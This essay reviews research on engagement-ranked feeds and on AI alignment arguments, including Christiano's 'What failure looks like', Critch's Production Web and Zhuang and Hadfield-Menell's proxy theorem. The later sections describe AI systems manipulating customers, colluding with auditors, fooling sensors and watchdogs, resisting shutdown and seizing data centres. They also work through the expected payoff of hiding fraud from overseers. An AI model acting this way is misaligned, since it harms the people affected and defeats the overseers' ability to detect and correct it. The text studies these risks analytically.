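A test from later in 2020 is a better example of a real conflict between users' judgement and engagement. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments that Facebook's engineers and data scientists called "P(Bad for the World)". The team posted the results on the company's internal network that November.

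Facebook first asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that had reached many people. A team at the company then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and ranked those posts lower in the feed. In early tests this made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watch how often people open it, which the company measures in "sessions". The team wrote in its summary that the results were good apart from the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach."

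In the second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. A larger number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

The first two steps are close to how developers build a reward model for a chatbot. So Facebook had a workable alternative to pure engagement, and adequate feedback was at least largely available. The survey question asked about the world, so users could consider harm to people who weren't on Facebook. However, people with opposite politics will disagree about which posts are bad for the world, and a partisan may give that label to accurate news. Roose and colleagues give no figures for how well the model predicted users' answers, but Facebook's team called the results good and looked for another approach because of the effect on sessions, not because of bad predictions.

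Facebook did select on another signal, sessions, when deciding what to release. This only partly replaced the users' judgements, since the approved version still used them but gave them less weight. How far the company went depends on how much sessions fell, which nobody has published. Giving up a large improvement to avoid a 0.1% fall would be very different from doing so to avoid a 5% fall. If the rule was that sessions must not fall at all, then no improvement in the feed, however large, could have justified even the smallest fall.

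A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changed the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who spoke to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. Neither point contradicts the team's own summary, because sessions can be decisive without being the only consideration, and the summary doesn't depend on what anyone told a reporter. Other considerations existed. Some employees said that executives had blocked or limited other tools because these would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of that work, denied this.

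The evidence on competition is much weaker. The account of the test doesn't mention any rivals. Facebook earned nearly all of its revenue by selling its users' attention to advertisers, and a monopolist that did the same would also lose money when people opened the app less often. Some of the lost sessions may have gone to TikTok or YouTube, and executives may have worried about that, but showing this would require a message in which they gave it as a reason. The test is good evidence that selling attention discourages a firm from using feedback it already has, but it doesn't show whether rivals made that pressure stronger.

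### When a longer session is bad news

Facebook could reply that lost sessions matter because users have lost something they enjoyed. As an employee said in a training video, people will probably leave the app if it is bad for them. A test from February 2018 gives this some support. A Facebook researcher almost completely turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that these users had a worse experience but Facebook made more money from them. So ranking by predicted engagement benefited users, and Facebook kept it even though it seemed to reduce revenue in the short run.

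Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out when more engagement means happier users. In their model, the platform wants only to improve its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a considered self that thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants.

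After each item, there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive self carries straight on to the next one. The considered self gets to decide only when this doesn't happen. It gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it is still interested. Time on the platform costs $W$ per item, the value of doing something else. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected net value to the considered self, $S$, are

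$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term of each formula covers the items the user wanted to see. The second covers the items the user keeps watching after having had enough, which lengthen the session but reduce its value. If $S$ is negative, the considered self doesn't open the app.

Suppose that $W=1$ and $\bar v=2$.

| Version of the feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net value |
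|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

An A/B test of session length would show the same gain, from five items to eight, for the second and third versions, although one makes the user three units better off and the other three units worse off. If a platform keeps increasing $p$, its test results keep improving until the last row, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. A further small increase makes the user quit, even though every earlier test looked like a success.

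Content that is hard to put down can also be more valuable. If $\bar v$ rises with $p$ as $2+0.8p$, some extra pull is good for the user, and the net value peaks at 6 when $p$ is 0.5. Session length keeps growing until $p$ is about 0.9, when users watch nearly 14 items and again gain nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two kinds of content to salad and potato chips, where a host who refills whichever bowl empties fastest does no harm if that bowl holds salad.

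The model therefore supports the companies' argument for some content and weakens it for the rest, and a company can't tell which is which from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of other data could help. Facebook had such data from its 2020 survey, so the kind of ignorance described in the model can't fully excuse its choice. The model assumes that users know what an average visit is worth to them, so although they may regret the end of a session, on average they are never worse off than if they had stayed away.

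### What Twitter users wanted to see

Milli and colleagues studied the gap between engagement and stated preferences on real feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, answering questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

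The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied among the chronological tweets. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and the ranked political tweets expressed 0.24 more hostility to the other side. The ranked tweets also left readers with a slightly worse view of their political opponents. Readers still slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18.

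Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Taken as evidence that users preferred the ranked feed's tweets, this result was wrong for political tweets and right, by a small margin, for tweets in general. This pattern roughly matches the mixture of chips and salad that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, although Milli and colleagues didn't test whether impulse was the cause.

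The researchers also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Better feedback from users thus left this spillover in place, because people don't seem to mind hostility aimed at someone else. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a good deal, and readers didn't get more tweets from their own side. A real feed has far more than twenty tweets to choose from, so either method might work differently there. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

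### The Meta election experiments

Feed ranking that makes people angry for a few minutes may not change what they believe. During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments on users who had agreed to take part. One experiment compared the usual ranked feeds with chronological ones, and another removed reshared posts. In a third, about 30% of the roughly 23,000 participants saw less from politically like-minded sources, according to Michigan Public (2023).

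The results came out in 2023. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the changes greatly affected what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but three months of them did not notably affect people's attitudes or their behaviour elsewhere. This is strong evidence against the claim that engagement ranking quickly makes users more polarised. It also fits with Michigan Public's figure that political news makes up only 3% of what people share on Facebook.

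The experiments don't settle whether engagement is a good objective, because a feed can waste people's time without changing their politics. They also changed the feeds of a few people while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else. A user with a chronological feed in 2020 still saw posts by parties that had spent two years learning what the ranking rewarded. Milli and colleagues raise this point about the chronological-feed experiment, and it also applies to their own audit.

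### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a person who gets nothing from a feed can stay away and be no worse off than if it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether this is true of TikTok and Instagram. Between July 2023 and April 2024, according to the trial's registry entry (Bursztyn, 2025), they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on losing access for four weeks. To encourage serious answers, they told the students that a random draw would set a real offer of money, which students would get only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept it.

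The results depended on who else would leave. The following averages for current users come from a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026):

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | would need to receive $55 | would need to receive $47 |
| The student leaves and others are asked to | would need to receive $39 | would need to receive $37 |
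| The student and all other participants on campus leave | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

About 90% of users put a positive value on their own access if everyone else stayed on the platform. Yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would rather have had the whole campus off it. The first and last rows together imply that being off TikTok is worth $79 more to the average user when nobody else is on it than when everybody is. This difference is the harm of being left out, which falls on people who don't use TikTok. With non-users included, the average student would pay $43 to have TikTok off campus.

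A firm can't detect this problem from return visits, or even from a careful survey about each person's own access. If it asked every user what TikTok was worth to them, it would correctly learn that they wanted to keep it and valued it at about $55 a month. But the harm comes from each user's effect on others. A competing app wouldn't necessarily help, because its users could put the same pressure on people who didn't join. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results strengthen the case for regulating design features that make people afraid of missing out, even in a competitive market.

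The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Students on one campus share a social life in a way that most adults don't, and few of them can have experienced a month in which everyone left Instagram. A simpler question gave a different result for TikTok. Only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of Instagram's users. For map apps, included as a comparison, the figure was 5% among all respondents. The study also measured the value of each platform as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the trap comes from ranking by engagement. Students could be just as afraid of missing out on an Instagram that showed posts in chronological order.

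## The argument that AI will pursue what is easy to measure, 2019 and 2020

Facebook's staff could see that their score rewarded the wrong posts, and the company could change the weights. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes a future in which people gradually lose the ability to do either. Christiano argues that institutions will rely more and more on AI systems that pursue measurable goals, that the measures will drift away from what people wanted, and that by then people won't be able to take back control.

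This is Part I of his post. Part II is about AI systems seeking influence, which could end in a sudden collapse. Both parts assume that researchers have failed to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Christiano wrote in the comments that he expected people to solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe, so Part I describes what failure would look like rather than what he thought would happen.

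### From Bob's vote to law enforcement

Christiano begins with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of his behaviour and search it for actions that lead to the vote. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder. No quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand why it should lead to a good outcome. Christiano gives five such pairs of goals:

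| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

The pair about crime has a precedent in CompStat, which Clarke (2020) discusses in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*. American police departments use CompStat to track crime, and it affects officers' pay and promotion. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke takes these figures from a podcast, so they are only a rough guide.

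Trial and error works well for the goals in the left-hand column. Machine learning lets people try far more strategies, so Christiano expects it to speed up progress on these goals more than on the others. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and he expects them to do the same when they use AI.

A company would judge its systems by profit, which at first roughly reflects what customers get. As the systems became better at raising profit, they would increasingly raise it by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Law enforcement would aim for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security, and would end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Legislation that only had to look helpful would make it harder for voters to see what was wrong. When investors tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would manipulate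 them into thinking they had succeeded.

For a while, people would notice such problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. But the systems would eventually become too complex for people to repair by reasoning alone. People would have to find repairs by trial and error too, choosing the ones that did best on some other measure. Millions of AI systems would also oppose large reforms, because the reforms would lower the scores they were working to raise.

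Christiano doesn't expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and experts would reasonably disagree about whether the situation was good or bad. Much of the public would sense a problem, but their demands for reform would mostly be badly aimed. A state that slowed down would fall behind others economically and militarily.

In the comments, Carl Shulman doubted that the world could stay in this condition for long. He thought that if people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as click-maximising feeds. If they had lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that an AI takeover could follow soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. He said he had focused on the last period in which people could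 still prevent the disaster, and that this period could be brief.

### How much of the argument depends on competition

About two years later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo read Part I as a story about competitive pressure to use narrow AI systems trained on simple metrics. He doubted that the pressure was strong enough, because the biggest technology companies had enormous cash reserves and governments could punish companies that caused serious harm. He also thought police forces and legislatures were unlikely to optimise too hard for anything, and that voters scrutinised laws too little. After a discussion with Christiano, Ngo added a note that his reading did not seem to be the intended one and that he no longer fully endorsed that part of his criticism.

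Christiano had replied that measurable goals are easier to pursue, so organisations that pursue them tend to do better and end up with more of the world's resources. He argued that AI would increase this advantage. He said he didn't mean narrow systems in particular and wasn't predicting fiercer competition.

Suppose that half of an economy belongs to organisations with measurable goals, which grow by 5% a year, and half to organisations with goals that are hard to measure, which grow by 3%. After 50 years, the first group has 72% of the economy. If AI raises the first group's growth to 10% and does nothing for the second, the first group has 96%. In both cases the second group becomes more than four times as rich as when it started, but with AI it controls only 4% of the economy. People could therefore get richer while losing influence over the future.

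The argument also assumes an oversight failure caused by a technical limit on feedback. Christiano accepts that future systems may understand the world in detail, but developers would still choose between them by trial and error, without understanding how the systems reason, and so could select only for results they can check. The argument further requires that a system rewarded for measured results over a few weeks will pursue them over years.

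Ngo questioned both points. Developers need so much feedback for training that each piece has to take little time and effort to produce, but they can check a finished system much more thoroughly. For example, they could follow its effects for a year and withdraw it if they found harm. Ngo argued that a system would not learn to game these checks if developers never used them in training. He also expected developers to train AI on many kinds of instructions, so that it would learn to follow instructions in general, including vague ones.

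Christiano replied that developers would find ways to train for the expensive checks too, perhaps with 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. He also thought that AI trained on instructions might learn to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly, which is another measurable goal. They didn't settle the disagreement, and Christiano said it was an open empirical question how training carries over to longer tasks.

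Ngo's expensive checks help only if the firm acts on the results, and Facebook only partly acted on the results of its "bad for the world" survey. A firm can therefore cause some of the harms in Part I even without a technical limit on feedback. The technical limit matters for Christiano's stronger claim that people will eventually be unable to tell what has gone wrong.

Competition mainly explains why people keep delegating to AI after they start to worry. A single authority controlling all AI would face the same technical problem, but it could slow down without falling behind a rival. If developers could train AI for hard-to-measure goals as cheaply and effectively as for measurable ones, organisations with hard-to-measure goals could keep up, and Christiano's argument would fail even in a very competitive world.

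### Five ways the mistake could become permanent

Clarke points out that Part I does not describe AI directly causing human extinction. The outcome it describes would be a permanent disaster only if people couldn't fix it later, and Clarke gives five reasons why they might be unable to.

The first reason is a collective action problem. Each organisation does better in the short term by using AI that pursues a proxy, even when everyone would be better off if they all held back. Clarke's example is a police department that keeps using cheap, racially biased prediction software. A chief who saw the problem and stopped using the software would risk a higher reported crime rate and a damaged career. The second reason is regulatory capture, in which the people who profit from these systems persuade regulators to leave them alone. Clarke mentions the $17 million that Facebook spent lobbying the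 American government as it considered new rules in 2019.

The third is that it would be unclear whether anything is wrong. Income, health statistics and reported life satisfaction would all look excellent, because the AI systems would be raising those numbers. Critics might be able to point only to a vague feeling that life could be better.

Clarke expects these three to delay a solution and two others to make the delay permanent. One is dependency. If AI did most medical and legal work, most medical and law schools would close, and soon nobody would have the skills to take over. Clarke compares this to learning that electricity will harm us in the long run. People would look for ways to modify the grid but would be very unlikely to give up electricity.

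The last is opposition by the AI systems themselves. They could mislead people about the state of the world, or resist being switched off because that would lower their scores. Clarke thinks this depends on how general the systems are. A police AI that only had to minimise complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who didn't complain, but it wouldn't run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining was useless. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave similar reasons why people could not undo the change. They would have no alternative to the automated systems, and the systems could stop them.

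Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. They sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. The tribes faced a collective action problem. Each had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but together they were giving up control of the country. In 1848, the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money.

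The situation was also ambiguous, because most early contact was peaceful and trade made the Māori richer at first. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land under an 1863 act and went to war to oppose Māori attempts to regain influence. By 1872, the British had substantial influence over the country's future.

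The case shows that a group can lose control through a series of reasonable decisions. Nobody in it chose a bad measure, so it supports the last part of Christiano's argument, that people may be unable to reverse what they have done, but not his claim about measurement. Clarke also chose the case because it fits the argument, and suggests that others look for cases where the same pressures did not lead to lock-in.

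Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that the New Zealand comparison was surprisingly good. He thought that dependency and opposition were the main reasons of the five to expect lock-in. He also questioned the example of police software, because a biased algorithm might still be better than biased officers, higher crime and higher costs. If Shah is right about the main reasons, less competition might give people more time but wouldn't remove the danger, because a monopolist can also forget how to manage without its AI systems and face opposition from them.

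### Objections from the history of computing

At the end of 2019, a LessWrong user called grue_slinky raised three objections in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, without claiming that any of them was decisive. The first is about the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

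According to the critique, people try a new method on everything, but soon notice where it fails and stop using it there; computers, for example, did not make anyone forget about love or justice. Commenters replied that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps over 90%, which has no precedent. They also replied that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, while newer systems can act before anyone has checked what they are doing.

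Dantzig also had adequate feedback, and used it, because anyone can see what is wrong with drinking 500 gallons of vinegar. His story is reassuring about tasks where people can judge the result, but Christiano worries about tasks where they can't.

The second objection is that machine learning was already widespread in 2019, yet there was no particular sign of Part I beginning. One commenter pointed to concern about unfair algorithms, since nobody has a good measure of fairness. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms make people more extreme because extreme people are easier to predict. The Meta election experiments are some evidence against Russell's claim, since three months of altered feeds did not notably change users' attitudes.

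Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score is a better example, and it supports Christiano's point about institutions that prefer measurable goals. But Facebook's own researchers noticed the harm, so it doesn't show that people had become unable to understand the problem.

The last objection is that there is no clear reason why measurement should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty with cause and effect. One commenter answered that progress would probably remove those other weaknesses. The commenter thought AI would probably also learn to do what people mean instead of what they measure, but that progress was most likely to fall short there. This seems reasonable, since a more capable AI system learns more from the same data but may still learn the wrong thing from a bad reward.

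### When any omission is costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), first presented in 2020, proves a result that makes part of this worry precise. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world. The true value $U$ rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so raising one without limit means lowering another. The person can't list everything that matters, so they give the AI a proxy that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes. The AI then maximizes the proxy.

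In an example with 10 units to divide between two goods, the true value is $\ln(s_1)+\ln(s_2)$ and the proxy is $s_1$ alone.

| $s_1$ (the proxy) | $s_2$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Pursuing the proxy helps at first, because the person has too little of $s_1$. Once the two goods are evenly split, pursuing it further does harm without limit. Each added unit of $s_1$ is worth less, while each unit taken from $s_2$ is worth more.

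Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show exactly when this happens in their model. The condition is that, for every level of value $u$, the set of achievable states worth at least $u$ is closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$. If the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true value down to any level, however low, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can keep rising without forcing true value down in this way.

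Both conditions matter in the example. If a law kept $s_2$ at 1 or more, the true value would never fall below 2.20. If the goods were perfect substitutes, with a true value of $s_1+s_2$, every way of dividing the 10 units would be worth 10, so the proxy would be harmless.

Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy can include only two of these. Whichever two it includes, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the designer eventually ends up worse off than at the start.

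The theorem depends on the AI placing no value at all on what the proxy omits. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) discusses Neth's objection that a proxy can also take everything into account, but too simply. The paper gives a condition under which a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be catastrophic.

In another of their models, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four outcomes 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A system that agrees with them on the first three but rates the crash 1.0 would pass a test that allows one disagreement in four, and would then cause the crash. This proves that such a test can miss a disastrous system, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard the AI optimises, such as having it choose from the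 best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one.

### The remedies they prove

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to stop the AI from changing anything the proxy leaves out. If $s_1$ is 2, $s_2$ is 5 and 3 units are unused, the AI can raise $s_1$ to 5, and true value goes from 2.30 to 3.22. If all the units are in use, it can't raise $s_1$. Under this restriction, any increase in a suitable proxy is a real improvement, but the AI has to leave unchanged a long list of things that nobody has written down.

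The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The person checks the world at regular intervals and rewards the attributes where a little more of the limited resource would currently add the most value. In the example, a small amount of extra resource adds $1/s_1$ per unit if it goes to the first good and $1/s_2$ if it goes to the second. Starting from 2 and 8, the person rewards $s_1$ until both goods reach 5, and then stops. If the person doesn't check until $s_1$ is 9, the true value has fallen to 2.20, below the 2.77 at the start. So the guarantee holds only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react.

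The AI must also be efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. Without this assumption, the AI could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

Combining the remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the AI leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose three goods share 12 units as 8, 3 and 1, and the true value is the sum of their logarithms, 3.18. The AI first moves units from the largest to the smallest, which gives 4.5, 3 and 4.5 and raises the value to 4.11. Further steps approach 4, 4 and 4, with a value of 4.16. The combination needs the assumptions of both remedies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each set would be hard to meet in practice.

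Christiano expects people to change the proxy regularly until the systems become too complex. The theorem doesn't resolve his concern, because it assumes that the person can always tell what matters most. It also assumes that the person wants to maximise true value, but a firm that wants return visits has no reason to change the proxy. A firm racing a rival might not wait for the next check. The model has only one person and no rivals, so it can't show whether competition makes either problem worse.

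### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare designing rewards to writing contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because people make mistakes, because courts can't enforce some terms and because thinking through every case costs too much. Reward designers have similar problems. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible answer to every prompt.

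People manage with incomplete contracts because culture and law fill many of the gaps. A human adviser paid by repeat business still works under norms of honesty and laws against negligence, even if the contract doesn't mention them. Training a chatbot on return visits doesn't teach it those norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can fill gaps in its instructions as people do, by drawing on these norms and institutions. Such AI could help where a developer wants good behaviour but can't specify it.

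In *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, slides for a talk on the same work, Hadfield (2018) cites a 1951 theorem by Arrow and Debreu. She summarises it as showing that perfect and complete markets align individual actions with social welfare. On this view, competition does harm where contracts and markets leave out something that matters, such as the accuracy of advice that users can't check.

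## Failures among many competing actors, 2021 to 2026

Competition might do great harm even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. In 2021, Christiano and Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, each published a story in which an economy run by AI destroys its human owners. They then argued in the comments over whether the competition or the machines were at fault.

### Moloch and structural risk

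The worry predates their debate. In the 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. He answered "Moloch", the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and blamed no person or group. Researchers later called an experiment with competing language models *Moloch's Bargain*.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the term "structural risk" for dangers that come from the way actors relate to each other. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives an example. Two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it attacks. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in another, human officers see the false report and retaliate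 as instructed. Everyone dies in both. A more reliable detector would help, but the countries would still distrust each other and have no good way to back down.

### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

Critch explains his robust agent-agnostic processes, or RAAPs, with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. The people in front choose the route, but different people can take the lead along the way, which makes it agent-agnostic.

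Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one company's AI systems might achieve little, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all companies face. Similarly, it can be easier to persuade a whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay behind.

A process that stays on course usually has a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects it when it drifts. Competition can be that mechanism in a market. Firms that are slow to automate lose business to faster ones, so the economy keeps automating even if some managers refuse. Critch doesn't treat such processes as agents with their own goals, and he doesn't think they are all bad. He supports, for example, Clark and Hadfield's proposal for a market in which organisations compete to regulate AI well.

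### The Production Web

In the first version of Critch's main story, 1a, several firms sell software that advises managers, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, and some use robots to build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

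People are slow to object because the goods are plentiful and very cheap. Lawyers can't show that consumers have been harmed, which is the test that competition law uses. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies and can't stop them. The machines gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

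Critch then changes who does what:

| Version | Which jobs go first | What banks and regulators do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management, then engineering | Companies abandon slow human-run banks for digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail |
| 1b | Engineering, then management | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Management, then engineering | Some banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others relax their rules or fall behind |

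In 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find that doing so would mean civil war. A fourth version, 1d, begins with free bargaining software and reaches the same end much faster. In all four versions, companies automate under competitive pressure, people lose control and the resources run out.

Critch wrote every version to end this way, so the versions illustrate a robust process but aren't evidence that the real economy contains one. Competition between companies also doesn't always lower standards. Critch cites policy research by Hunt that found historical races to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom.

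Critch describes the disaster both as something many agents each contributed to and as the result of competitive pressure that gradually pushed people out. He considers both descriptions correct. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against harming or sidelining people, and the second suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary, but admits that nobody has worked out what level of pressure is tolerable.

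### Better sensors, fewer reports

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), which appeared soon afterwards, describes a world where alignment is harder, and society more competent, than Christiano expected. The story begins with a boom in which AI designs factories, invests money and plans for war. Soon people can't judge the designs or the investment advice, so they judge the AI by its results. They check that the money in their accounts is growing, that customers like the products and that their cities are safe in simulated wars.

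At first there are scandals. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city still look good.

People respond sensibly by penalising the adviser when a fraud comes to light months later, revising the factory's reward when someone corrects an audit, and watching the city by satellite as well as by radio. If someone might tamper with one camera, they install a hundred more. The systems learn to look further ahead and avoid anything that people will later recognise as a problem.

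However, a system can avoid a penalty for fraud by hiding the fraud better. In our own example, suppose a system gains 10 points of reward from a fraud and loses 50 if anyone finds out. With a 30% chance of discovery, it would lose 5 points on average, so it stays honest. If it can give up 2 points to cut that chance to 10%, it would gain 3 points on average from the fraud. More cameras help only while people can add them faster than the systems learn to evade them.

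In the story, people eventually fall behind because machines build the sensors too. People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but a watchdog trained to find frightening stories always finds one, so people stop listening. In the end, the machines seize the data centres, disable or fool the sensors, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while every report still shows that all is well.

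The owners in this story use every judgement they can get and don't ignore good feedback in favour of a more profitable measure, so their failure is one of oversight. Competition makes this failure harder to escape. For a long time people could still shut the factories down while experts worked out what was going on, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Governments also adopt new safeguards only if these don't make the country less competitive. Christiano imagined about three years between a slightly strange world and one beyond human control, and thought a slower change would be much less dangerous because people would have more time to solve the problem.

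### Where would an aligned firm go wrong?

Christiano didn't see how the Production Web could happen if the machines were aligned. Critch describes its companies as roughly "maximizing production", and Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would do that. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and invest heavily, but to give its shareholders something they wanted. If food and oxygen were running out, its AI would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to secure electricity. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

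Critch replied by describing how that conversation might stop happening. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to carry on without meeting. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

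Christiano answered that this chief executive is misaligned. He said alignment research is supposed to prevent a system from keeping its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. He and Critch disagreed partly about the word "aligned", which Christiano treats as all or nothing and Critch treats as a matter of degree. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. A tiny fault in each decision could therefore matter a great deal over a million decisions, but only if the faults build up and nobody corrects them.

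One commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work the checks take. If a small team could do them in a couple of days, a system that drifts without them is only slightly misaligned, and competition is to blame for the decision to skip them. If they take a large fraction of the effort needed to train the system, the system was badly misaligned to begin with.

The two also disagreed about how much a firm loses by caring about people. Christiano thought it was very little. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is nearer a third, which strengthens his point.

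But the calculation covers only money spent on people, while Critch's boards worry that checking will slow their companies' growth. If checks halved a company's growth rate, it would grow only 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and its share of the economy would fall by 99%. Christiano's answer depends on alignment being good enough that owners rarely need to check.

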